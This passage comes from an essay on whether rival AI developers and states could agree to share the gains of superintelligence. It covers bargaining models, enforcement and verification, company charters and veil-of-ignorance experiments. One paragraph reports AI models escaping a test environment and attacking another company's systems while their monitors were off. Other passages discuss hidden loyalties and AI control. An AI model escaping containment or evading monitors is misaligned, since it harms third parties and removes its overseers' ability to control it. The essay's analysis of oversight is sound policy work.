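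Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his example, 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else. If heaven is worth 1, hell −100 and nothing 0, a lottery to pick the dictator is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to each of the other 99 percent. They would rather have nothing than enter the lottery, so the 1 percent can demand all the resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator.

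The designers of a value target can choose a different starting point, but the alternatives have faults too. Cederborg notes that if the delegates simply voted, a narrow majority could do anything it liked to everyone else. He proposes that the AI count a wish about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone, because their wish to punish would not count. He thinks the same problem arises with any AI that does what a group wants, because each person in a group of billions has almost no control over which wishes about her the AI adopts.

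Rivals in a race can't choose a different starting point so easily, because their lottery will take place if they fail to agree. Suppose two ordinary contenders with linear utility each have a 45 percent chance of winning, and a third has a 10 percent chance. If the third would merely keep everything for itself, the other two each need 45 percent of the prize to give up racing, which leaves 10 percent for the third.

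Now suppose the third contender would do terrible harm if it won, and the other two consider that harm four times as bad as winning everything is good. Racing is then worth only 0.45 − 0.40, or 0.05, to each of them. If the third made and kept a promise to harm nobody, the other two would each accept as little as 5 percent, so it could demand up to 90 percent despite having only a 10 percent chance of winning. The other two could do much better by first agreeing to keep the third from winning.

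## Would the winner keep the bargain?

Most of the calculations so far assume that everyone keeps the pact, but whoever wins the race will do better by breaking it. Suppose two evenly matched contenders with square-root utility agree to share the prize equally. Before the race, the pact gives each an expected utility of 0.71, compared with 0.50 without it. Afterward, the winner has a utility of 0.71 if it hands over half the prize and 1 if it keeps everything. If it has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can force it to share.

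A contender that intends to cheat also has reason to sign. If its rival is honest, the cheat gets the whole prize when it wins and half when it loses, which is worth about 0.85 on average. So signing is little evidence of what a contender will do after it wins. If both sides intend to cheat, the pact is worth the same as racing without one.

An honest contender can gain from a pact that its rival might break. At even odds, with square-root utility, it should sign if it thinks its rival is at least 41 percent likely to share after winning. A favorite has less to gain, so it needs more trust: 62 percent if its own chance of winning is 60 percent, and 97 percent if its chance is 70 percent. In Forethought's example with logarithmic utility, 8 percent is enough at even odds, because without a pact the contender has an even chance of losing almost everything.

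Risk aversion also reduces the gain from cheating. On a scale where losing is 0 and winning everything is 1, breaking an equal pact gains the winner 0.50 with linear utility, 0.29 with square-root utility and about 0.08 in Forethought's example. A mild sense of honor or a wish to avoid domestic opposition might then be enough to make a very risk-averse winner keep its word. But the winner's leaders may not be the people who signed the pact, and they may be less risk-averse.

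A punishment deters a purely selfish winner only if it leaves the winner with less than the pact would. Under an equal pact, the punishment must destroy more than half of the prize. Each contender therefore has a reason to want to be bound in advance, provided that its rival is bound too.

### The strains of commitment

Rawls considered a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice*. He argued that people in the original position must consider the "strains of commitment." Their agreement is final, so they can't sign in good faith unless they expect to be able to keep it whatever position they turn out to hold. He used this against the principle of maximizing average utility, which could require people at the bottom of society to accept worse lives so that others could have better ones. He doubted that they could willingly keep such an agreement.

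The loser would gladly keep the terms of an AI pact, but the winner would find it harder. Rawls thought that well-off people could accept limits on their advantages, partly because their own well-being depends on everyone else's cooperation. A winner would not have this reason if its AI could do all the work and defend it against everyone else.

The parties could reduce the winner's incentive to cheat by letting it keep more than half. If the winner keeps 80 percent and the loser gets 20, evenly matched contenders do almost as well as with an equal split, and the winner's gain from cheating falls from 0.29 to 0.11. But this split does less to slow the race than an equal one.

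Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, can imply that the winner should share even if nobody can force it to. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its position. The usual example is a reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin and pays you $10,000 on heads, but only if it predicts that you would pay $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. By the same reasoning, a winner should share if, before anyone knew who would win, a policy of mutual sharing looked better than racing. Many people reject this reasoning, because someone who knows that the coin landed tails loses $100 by paying. It is also unclear how far back the agent should go to choose its policy. And in a race, the policy benefits a contender only if its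 rival's willingness to share depends on it, for instance because the rival can predict what the contender would do. Governments and companies are hard to predict in this way.

### How could rivals enforce a pact?

Rivals could try to prevent anyone from winning outright. Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow in proportion, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast or tried to grab too much. This can work if each side can see the other's strength, no single violation can settle the contest, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on similar conditions in their nuclear treaties, and even limited their missile defenses so that both would remain vulnerable. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project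 that gets too close to dominance.

For example, suppose two powers each receive 5 units of resources a year. A power that cheats gets 8 units in the first year, but retaliation then cuts it to 3 a year forever. If each power values every year 90 percent as much as the year before, cooperating is worth 50 and cheating is worth 35. But suppose cheating might produce a decisive strategic advantage, which would give the cheater all 10 units every year, for a total value of 100. If the chance of this is more than about 23 percent, cheating has a higher expected value than cooperating. Forethought's main worry is that a power could develop the decisive technology in secret. Retaliation no longer works once a power has that technology.

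The powers could instead negotiate in stages. An initial deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad deal and may make a first agreement easier to reach. But the second deal will reflect how strong each side has become. In the 10,000-unit example, if the odds had moved from even to 90–10, the stronger side would get about 70 percent of whatever was left to divide.

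Advanced AI could also let each side bind itself to the bargain. Forethought imagines a more precise version of Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. AI systems would punish any violation in proportion to its size, even when punishment no longer served their own side's interests. Each power could also install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. It would be difficult to show a rival that these systems do what their owner claims. They would have to threaten more than half of the prize to deter a selfish winner, so a malfunction would be a disaster. A power with a much more capable new AI might also find a way to switch off the older system meant to restrain it.

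If the two powers built an enforcer together, neither would have to rely on the other's promises about its own machines. They could create an impartial military strong enough to stop either of them and put it under the control of AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. In the past, any such force would have been too tempting a target for capture. Forethought thinks AI controllers could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check, because both sides would have designed them. But the two powers would then have to solve most of the problem of building a trustworthy superintelligence before they had any protection from each other.

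Forethought also suggests that the powers could gradually merge, as European Union members merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies. If they merged AI development, neither side would have a separate project that could win. But the projects would need to merge before one had a clear lead, and a strong favorite might refuse equal terms. According to *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom thought that an international project might have to be nearly isolated from the rest of the world, a level of security that is almost infeasible. A software developer in the same discussion expected such a project to run late and over budget, because small teams of people who know each other well write the best software. The merged project's computers would also have to be in some country, whose government might seize them.

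Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not. The methods could reinforce one another. For example, a balance of power could protect the two sides while they built a joint enforcer. But all of the methods need to be in place before anyone gains a decisive lead, and leaders may hesitate to trust their country's future to untested devices.

### Could the AI itself keep the promise?

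If every contender built the same equal-weight target into its AI before anyone knew who would win, the winner wouldn't have to decide whether to share, because its AI would already be pursuing everyone's interests. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes CEV as something that Alice, Bob and Carol can agree on now for an AI that Dennis and Evelyn will develop later. He thinks the parties could set up commitment mechanisms or checks and balances now to keep Dennis and Evelyn working on CEV.

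Agreeing on a superintelligence's values has an important advantage over dividing resources. The agreement might need checking only until a superintelligence was securely pursuing those values, whereas a division of resources needs enforcement for as long as both sides exist.

But Yudkowsky wants CEV to be the target of a project's second AI. He thinks the first should be more limited and carry out a relatively simple task to remove the immediate danger. On this plan, somebody would control an extremely powerful AI before the one that serves everyone equally was built, and would have to keep the promise voluntarily.

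The ability to correct mistakes creates a similar problem. Developers want to be able to retrain an AI or shut it down if they find they gave it the wrong goals, but a winner with that ability could also replace the equal-weight target with its own. Giving it up would make the pact much more credible, but any error in the target may then be permanent. Developers could instead require several rivals to consent to any change, but that would protect the losers only as long as the winner couldn't get around the requirement.

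A rival would also have to verify that the developers had trained the system toward the target in the published documents, that the training had worked, and that nobody had added a hidden loyalty. It would need to confirm that the system it had inspected was the one running, and that there was no second project elsewhere. Inspectors can already check some of this by reading documents and examining computers, but nobody has a reliable way to confirm what a highly capable AI will pursue in situations that its developers haven't tested.

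Current oversight is far from that standard. In July this year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI didn't realize its own models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. A rival's inspectors would have much less access than OpenAI's own staff.

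A proposal in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* might make verification easier. One team in a single location would write all of the software while outside teams followed its work and looked for flaws. Any outside team that found a bug might take over the prestigious job of writing the AI. Rival governments could supply the outside teams, but they would then learn how to build the system themselves, which the leader would probably want to prevent. Forethought hopes that AI could eventually check compliance without passing on such secrets.

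### What have developers promised?

No leading developer has promised to give everyone equal weight. Several have promised something weaker, with different degrees of legal force.

The best-known promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which commits OpenAI to use any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power." The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This might apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

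OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival is unusual because it applies when OpenAI is losing. Keeping it would make the race less dangerous but would not guarantee OpenAI a share of the result. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival qualified. The promise about benefits would apply if OpenAI won, but OpenAI could meet a loose standard of benefiting everyone while giving its shareholders far more than anyone else.

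Some of this gained legal backing when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new for-profit company must share its controlling nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. The nonprofit must give the state at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

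The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists using the Charter's principles among OpenAI's commitments. It also explains that the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity." The farmer in Kenya therefore formally has a legal representative, but only Delaware voters choose that person.

These agreements are binding, but a court would struggle to work out what a mission this broad requires. OpenAI has also changed its mission statement before, cutting it in 2024 from several sentences to one and dropping the reference to safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's mission, but it is not very independent of the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, nine of the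 nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound to stop competing and help a rival. In April 2026, its chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman 2026), a set of five new principles that doesn't include this promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI will resist the concentration of power and wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. But he wrote that the principles may change, and promised only to be open about when, how and why.

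After OpenAI changed its principles, Desmarais (2026) concluded that the company now emphasizes AGI less than it once did. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed the new principles as those guiding its work, although the Charter remained on its website. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company whether the Charter's promise still stands and how it would carry it out. Even if the promise stands, a court would have little to enforce, because the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

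Private citizens have not managed to hold OpenAI to its founding promises. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit structure. Fortune (2026) reported that a California jury rejected his claims in May because he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version prohibits Claude from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. This is closer to a promise that the AI would keep, because a company trying to take over the world would need its AI's help. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, which also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including efforts to correct or retrain Claude. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialized model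 the company builds, and outsiders have no contract that would let them enforce it. Even if the prohibition worked perfectly, it would prevent a takeover without guaranteeing anyone an equal share.

No leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause, a binding contract to give money to a body that would distribute it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a firm might try to escape one by moving its profits to another company in the same group, paying them out to shareholders early, or selling its AI to a firm that hadn't signed. They suggest that the clause cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, and count the proceeds of any sale as profit. American law already stops a firm from paying dividends out of money it needs for its debts. O'Keefe and colleagues expect other loopholes to remain.

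OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' profits and gave anything above the cap to its nonprofit. Not For Private Gain notes that the 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake now worth nearly $200 billion. The difference would matter most if OpenAI became enormously successful. If investors' capped profits came to $1 trillion and the company was eventually worth $100 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $99 trillion under the cap but only $25 trillion from a 25% stake. O'Keefe and colleagues' warning about waiting too long seems to apply even after a firm has made its promise, since OpenAI dropped the cap as its prospects improved.

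In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack studied whether a firm would still want such a clause after learning it was ahead. They used Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader with a small lead cuts back on safety. For example, suppose two firms have capabilities of up to 2 points and consider losing half as bad as a disaster. A leader 0.25 points ahead would choose a safety level of 0.5, giving it an expected payoff of 0.5. If both firms had promised their entire windfall to causes they valued 70 percent as much as keeping the money, neither would have a reason to cut back on safety, and the leader's expected payoff would be 0.7. The leader would therefore keep the clause, although it would prefer to reduce the promise to about 59 percent of the windfall, just enough to keep the race safe.

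Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw, but this seems too optimistic. A leader that is at least 0.5 points ahead would build its AI safely anyway, so it would expect a payoff of 1 without the clause and 0.7 with it. With the settings above, the leader is that far ahead in about 56 percent of races. Their results also concern a leader that is still racing. Once a firm has won safely, it no longer needs its rivals' restraint, and Bova and colleagues accept that it might be powerful enough to disrupt a court case against it.

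### Binding people too early

A pact strong enough to bind the winner would also bind people who had misunderstood what they were signing. Forethought distinguishes their regret from that of someone who loses a fair bet, whose reasoning could still have been sound. People who give up a claim to vast resources because they can't imagine a use for them may later realize that their reasoning was bad from the start. Societies already stop children from signing long-term employment contracts, taking on debt or getting married, because they may not understand what they are giving up. Early in the transition to superintelligence, adults might be in a similar position.

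Forethought suggests letting people make these deals only if they can show that they understand the stakes. But people already disagree about how much understanding to require for organ donation or euthanasia, and it is hard to see who would judge whether a government understands enough.

Another safeguard is a rule for canceling unwise deals. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, and from extremely unfair ones. Forethought would allow cancellation on broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could ask a future AI model to judge whether a deal was unwise. This would make a deal safer to sign but easier to escape. A winner that wanted to keep everything could claim that the deal had been a mistake, and it might control the AI that judged the claim. Choosing the judge in advance would help only if the winner couldn't replace it.

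Limiting the size of deals reduces the conflict between caution and enforcement. Forethought gives the example of forbidding anyone to stake more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Two contenders might pool a tenth of the prize and split it evenly, leaving the winner with 95 percent and the loser with 5. At even odds and with square-root utility, this gives each an expected utility of 0.60, which achieves almost half of the improvement over racing that a full equal split offers. The winner's gain from cheating falls from 0.29 to 0.03. This pact would be much easier to keep, but it would do very little to slow the race.

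Forethought also suggests limiting early deals to who owns resources, without settling how the owners will use them. An equal-weight target would settle how resources are used, because it guides what the AI does with everything. CEV reduces the risk of regret by fixing a procedure instead of a list of values.

But people can make mistakes about procedures too. If contenders had written the parliamentary version of CEV into a binding pact before Cederborg pointed out how much leverage it gives to fanatics, they would have needed a way to amend the pact. A winner could use the same power to rewrite the target in its own favor.

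## Do people and states agree to share when they do not know who will win?

Since the 1970s, researchers have run veil-of-ignorance experiments, in which people choose how to divide money before they know which share they will get. Most subjects will give up some money for protection against the worst position. Far fewer choose full equality when it makes the group poorer. Governments have also signed agreements before they knew who would benefit most, but those agreements usually barred everyone from taking a prize instead of dividing it.

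### Choosing an income rule before learning your income

Rawls predicted that people in his original position would agree unanimously and would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested both predictions. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) pooled these experiments with others at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

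Groups of five students considered four rules for distributing income. One maximized the lowest income and another maximized the average. The other two also maximized the average, but one guaranteed everyone a minimum and the other limited the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In the standard version, the students first tried the rules individually for small payments. Then they discussed the rules as a group and tried to agree on one. A random draw assigned each member an income only after the group had chosen a rule. If the members couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

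Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about 78 percent chose a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximize the average, and only one chose Rawls's rule of maximizing the lowest income. The pooled results include versions in which the experimenters removed all references to justice and others in which the students chose how to divide losses from a $40 credit.

Rawls was right that people could agree. All 76 groups that needed unanimity and had no time limit reached it, usually after about 25 minutes. The seven groups that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly stopped the discussion after five minutes. But students who failed to agree faced only a random distribution, so none of them could hope to win everything by holding out, whereas the favorite in an AI race can.

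The groups that chose a minimum income set it at different levels. In North America the average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above the experiment's hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. In Warsaw it was nearly $20,000. In the discussions, students worried about people going hungry but also wanted to keep a reason to work, and many disliked a ceiling on incomes. One student proposed the widest possible range so that at least somebody would get "a real good payoff."

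None of the four rules was an equal split. Raising the lowest income also tended to lower the average, so these groups were deciding how much average income to give up for a higher minimum. Two contenders dividing a fixed prize don't face this tradeoff, because every division gives the same average. Both an 80–20 split and an equal split would meet a guaranteed minimum of 20 percent. The experiments therefore support a generous minimum for the loser, but provide little evidence on whether people would go further and split equally when that would not lower the average.

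In some versions, the students' incomes depended on how well they corrected spelling mistakes in difficult texts by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, but they had to choose a rule before learning what the task was. They were behind a partial veil, because they knew their own talents but not whether those talents would be useful. One student was confident of earning good money in ordinary life but feared making nothing in the experiment, and so wanted a system that guaranteed everyone something.

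Students who thought they knew their prospects could reason differently. One opposed aiming for an average income because "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money." A contender that has most of the computing power and believes it will decide the race is more like this student than the worried one.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents built on language models. Twenty-nine of their 33 groups chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 groups in the human sample they used. Three AI groups and seven human groups failed to agree.

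The AI results changed when Deck and colleagues varied the models or the language. Fourteen of 33 groups of Chinese models chose Rawls's rule, but only four groups of American models did. When the agents worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four in English. If governments relied on AI advisers to negotiate a pact, the choice of adviser might affect the terms.

### Caution or a taste for fairness?

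People might choose equality behind a veil of ignorance because they fear ending up at the bottom or because they dislike inequality. A contender that joins a pact to share only out of caution has no reason to keep sharing once it has won, but one that dislikes inequality still does.

Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated the two motives. Her working paper of the same title, published under an earlier name as Hörisch (2008), describes the experiment in detail. She asked 167 students in Mannheim to divide 12 units of money between two positions. Every unit they moved from the first position to the second lost half its value, so they could leave the division at 12 and 0 or make it fully equal at 4 and 4.

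Some students knew that they held the first position and decided how much to give a stranger. Others decided before a random draw assigned one position to them and the other to a stranger. Every student also faced a version with the same random draw but no stranger, in which the money for the other position wasn't paid. Only caution could motivate a transfer in that version.

Students who knew they held the first position gave up 1.6 units on average. Those behind the veil gave up 3.5, and those deciding only for themselves gave up 3.1, so caution could explain most of the difference between the first two groups. Involving a stranger had a clear effect only among women, who gave up 5.0 units behind the veil and 3.7 when nobody else was involved. Men gave up about 2.8 and 2.7 respectively.

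Behind the veil, 13.7 percent of students chose full equality (4 and 4), compared with 4.2 percent of those deciding only for themselves. About a quarter of women behind the veil chose it, and about 9 percent of men. Another 27.5 percent of all students behind the veil transferred nothing.

Under the utility functions in the earlier examples, someone who cared only about their own money would transfer 4 units in this experiment if they had square-root utility, leaving 8 and 2, and 6 units if they had logarithmic utility, leaving 6 and 3. The average student deciding alone was slightly less cautious than someone with square-root utility and much less cautious than someone with logarithmic utility. This is weak evidence about governments, since the students earned only about 16 euros each, but it is a reason to distrust the very high acceptance thresholds in Forethought's logarithmic example.

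The same results are more encouraging for an equal split between evenly matched contenders. Among students deciding only for themselves, 68 percent transferred some money, even though half of any transfer was lost. Hörisch points out that if transfers had been free, every risk-averse person would have chosen 6 and 6. So at even odds, and with no loss from sharing, at least two-thirds of these students should have preferred an equal split to the gamble.

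Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022) also found that caution and fairness are different attitudes. In *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, they gave people pairs of problems with the same possible payoffs. People chose a risky portfolio for themselves in one problem, and a distribution of wealth for a group, without knowing their own place in it, in the other. In the version published in 2025, they report that people's attitudes to equality were unexpectedly independent of their attitudes to risk.

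*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) compared people's attitudes to gambles over their own life satisfaction with their attitudes to inequality in society. If people treated a society as a lottery over positions, as Harsanyi did, the two attitudes would match. But 73 percent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves, and this had no significant relationship to their politics. A negotiator's attitude to risk might therefore not predict how equal a future they want, and even a cautious negotiator might care only about securing a minimum.

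Estimates of how many people choose the best possible outcome for the worst-off vary widely. In two other paid experiments that Hörisch cites, about 20 percent of people did so. In a 1979 experiment on dividing $3 between the high and low scorers in a motor skill test, 52 percent did so when they didn't know which scorer they were, compared with 13 percent when they knew. In a 1993 study with unpaid decisions, the figure was between 65 and 83 percent. People may find it easier to favor equality when their own money isn't involved.

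### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to a decision about AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined a group of four that earned money by harvesting trees, with an AI assistant that could help. Some fields had many more trees than others.

Participants chose whether the assistant would gather as many trees as possible, which meant helping the people with the best fields, or help the people with the worst ones. They could not choose an equal split, or a guaranteed minimum with maximization above it, although both options matter for insurance. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose after.

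In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. In the two largest, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing that rule by 2.6 and 2.2. If someone who knew their field had an even chance of choosing it, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise that chance to about 72 percent. The effect disappeared when Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B," although participants still saw charts of the results.

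Fairness seemed to matter more than caution. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5 percent. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have described a cautious choice as a fair one. Most of them also chose to help the worst-off when they knew the other group members were computer programs, which could not benefit from fairness.

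This result is closer to Rawls's prediction than the Frohlich and Oppenheimer results are, partly because people in this study who wanted both a guaranteed minimum and high total earnings had to give up one. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that researchers test mixed rules and other rules, such as giving everyone equal benefits. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, members of the team call the work a proof of concept with a fairly small number of people in the United Kingdom.

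### When people learn their position

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice. After the harvest, they assigned each participant a random field for an imaginary extra round and asked which rule they would choose now. Some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field, so they could expect to earn more by switching. Among these participants in the second study, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position when they first chose.

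These results give some hope that a winner would keep a pact, but with large qualifications. A third of the people who had chosen behind the veil still switched rules, even though the round was imaginary and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50. The veil also made almost no difference among people who had chosen to maximize the total and now had a poor field. Only 29 percent of them kept their rule, about the same as among people who had known their position.

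Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) describes two experiments that had the opposite result. In them, 138 people voted on how to divide rewards, first before they knew what status they would have and then after a game of chance had given them a high or low one. At first, they preferred inequality that favored the top. Once they knew their status, people at the top were satisfied with the rules, while people at the bottom wanted more equality. Their views kept changing as their status changed over five rounds.

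In this case, the losers wanted to renegotiate because the original rules favored the winners. Under a pact to share equally, the winner would be the one who wanted to renegotiate. So an agreement that almost everybody accepts before knowing who will win can be hard to sustain afterward, and who is most likely to reject it depends on its terms.

In an AI race, people also learn their position gradually and can respond by taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of online participants played companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and could see their rival's previous choice, earnings and progress. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a private setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

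The main finding was that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. This matches the models of desperate laggards and supports signing a pact before anyone falls far behind. But the experimenters didn't let players agree to share the prize, so it is unclear whether a guaranteed share would have kept the laggards careful.

### Treaties signed before anyone knew the prize

Two Cold War treaties look like examples of rivals giving up a prize before they knew who could take it. By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did not require any country to give up its claim or recognize another's, but it banned new claims while it was in force.

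Forethought thinks uncertainty helped countries agree to the Antarctic Treaty. The treaty let any signatory call for a review after 30 years, partly because none of them could tell what Antarctica's resources might be worth, and this option arguably made an agreement possible. But the countries had more immediate reasons to sign. Scientists from all 12 had just cooperated in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and neither superpower wanted a military contest there. The treaty also left out mining, the hardest question, so the signatories' uncertainty allowed them to postpone dividing the resources.

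When the Antarctic Treaty's first 30 years ended in 1991, no country asked for the review it allowed. The parties had negotiated rules for mining in 1988, but these never took effect because Australia and France refused to join. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead. The agreement outlasted its first 30 years, but nobody had found a resource valuable and easy enough to extract to make breaking it worthwhile. Success in Antarctica also could not have made one country strong enough to ignore the rest.

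The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, and declared that they should explore space for the benefit of all. It came two years before the first people landed on the Moon, while the superpowers were still competing to get there, so each could reasonably fear that the other would claim it. But the United Nations General Assembly had already endorsed the ban on claims in 1963, and the two powers had other reasons to want a treaty, including keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. They may have valued the ban as insurance against losing the race, but the timing alone doesn't show that this was why they agreed to it.

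The American lead soon became obvious, as the United States landed 12 astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 and the Soviet Union landed none. The United States kept its promise, and Congress even specified that the flag the astronauts planted was not a claim to territory. But nobody could settle the Moon or profit from it, so the United States gave up almost nothing by keeping the promise.

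After winning the race to the Moon, the United States was less willing to share the Moon's resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to share the benefits of lunar resources fairly, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. In 2015, the United States passed a law letting its citizens own resources they extract in space. The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted a commitment to benefit all countries while it was vague and nobody could extract anything, but the countries most able to use the resources rejected a system for dividing them.

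This is a warning for an AI pact that only promises to benefit everyone. The two treaties still show that rivals will accept equal limits under uncertainty. But when nobody may claim the Moon, the parties don't have to agree on how to divide it. Superintelligence would be much harder to leave unclaimed, because its builders must give it some set of values.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a different case because five countries had already tested nuclear weapons, so everyone knew who was ahead. The treaty offered other countries civilian nuclear help in return for a promise not to build the bomb. The bargain was very unequal, as one would expect in that situation. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian help was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without them, though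 protection by nuclear-armed allies also mattered.

### Courts as insurance

Politicians who write constitutions face uncertainty more like an AI contender's. They know who they are and roughly how popular they are, but they don't know who will win later elections. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued that this can lead them to create strong, independent courts. A party that might soon be in opposition may want a court that can protect it from the next government, while a party that expects to govern for a long time has little reason to let judges overrule it.

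Suppose, for example, that without a strong court, governing is worth 1 to a party and being in opposition is worth 0. With a strong court, governing is worth 0.9 and opposition 0.4. The party is better off with the court if its chance of governing is below 80 percent. A clear favorite would refuse the court, just as it would refuse an equal pact.

Ginsburg compared new democracies in Asia. When South Korea wrote its constitution in 1987, several political forces were of similar strength, and it created a powerful constitutional court that ordinary citizens could use. In Taiwan, where one party had long dominated, judicial power grew more slowly. In 2014, Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested the theory with data from about 200 countries over more than two centuries. They found that electoral competition helped explain which countries gave courts the power to review laws, while the evidence for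 rival explanations, such as countries copying one another, was weaker.

It is easier for politicians to create a court than to keep from interfering with it. The political scientist Maria Popova compared Russia and Ukraine in the early 2000s and found that courts were less independent in Ukraine, although its politics were more competitive. She argued that insecure leaders have more to gain from pressuring judges, because a favorable ruling may keep them in power. This is the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts. Similarly, uncertainty about who will build superintelligence first makes contenders want every possible advantage as well as protection against losing.

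Hungary created a strong constitutional court at the end of communist rule, when nobody could be sure who would govern. After the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it restricted the court's power over budget and tax laws and then added judges. A court like this protects the losing parties as long as no party wins by enough to change the rules, and a decisive strategic advantage would be a far larger victory than Fidesz's.

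Even where these courts work, they don't give parties equal power. The winner still governs, and the losers keep their rights and another chance to compete. As in the laboratory, people who are unsure of their future position seem to care more about limiting how badly they can do than about everyone getting the same outcome.

### Offers to share advanced AI

The two leading countries' offers on AI concern access to technology and a role in setting rules. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, which proposed exporting American AI systems to allies and partners. A few days later, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China also promised to help developing countries build their own AI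 capabilities.

Neither proposal would require the country that made it to share anything after winning. An ally that buys American systems, or a country that receives Chinese help, benefits during the race but gets no guaranteed share of what a superintelligence later produces and no say in the winning system's values. The supplier could also stop helping once it no longer needed their support. AI companies' promises to benefit humanity go further in their wording, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

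The United States talks about winning and China talks about cooperation, which is roughly what we would expect from the insurance argument if the United States is the favorite in the race. But both also have simpler motives, since the United States wants customers for its technology and China wants influence in developing countries. A clearer test would be whether either government offers to accept the same limits on its own projects that it asks of its rival, with inspections to verify compliance.
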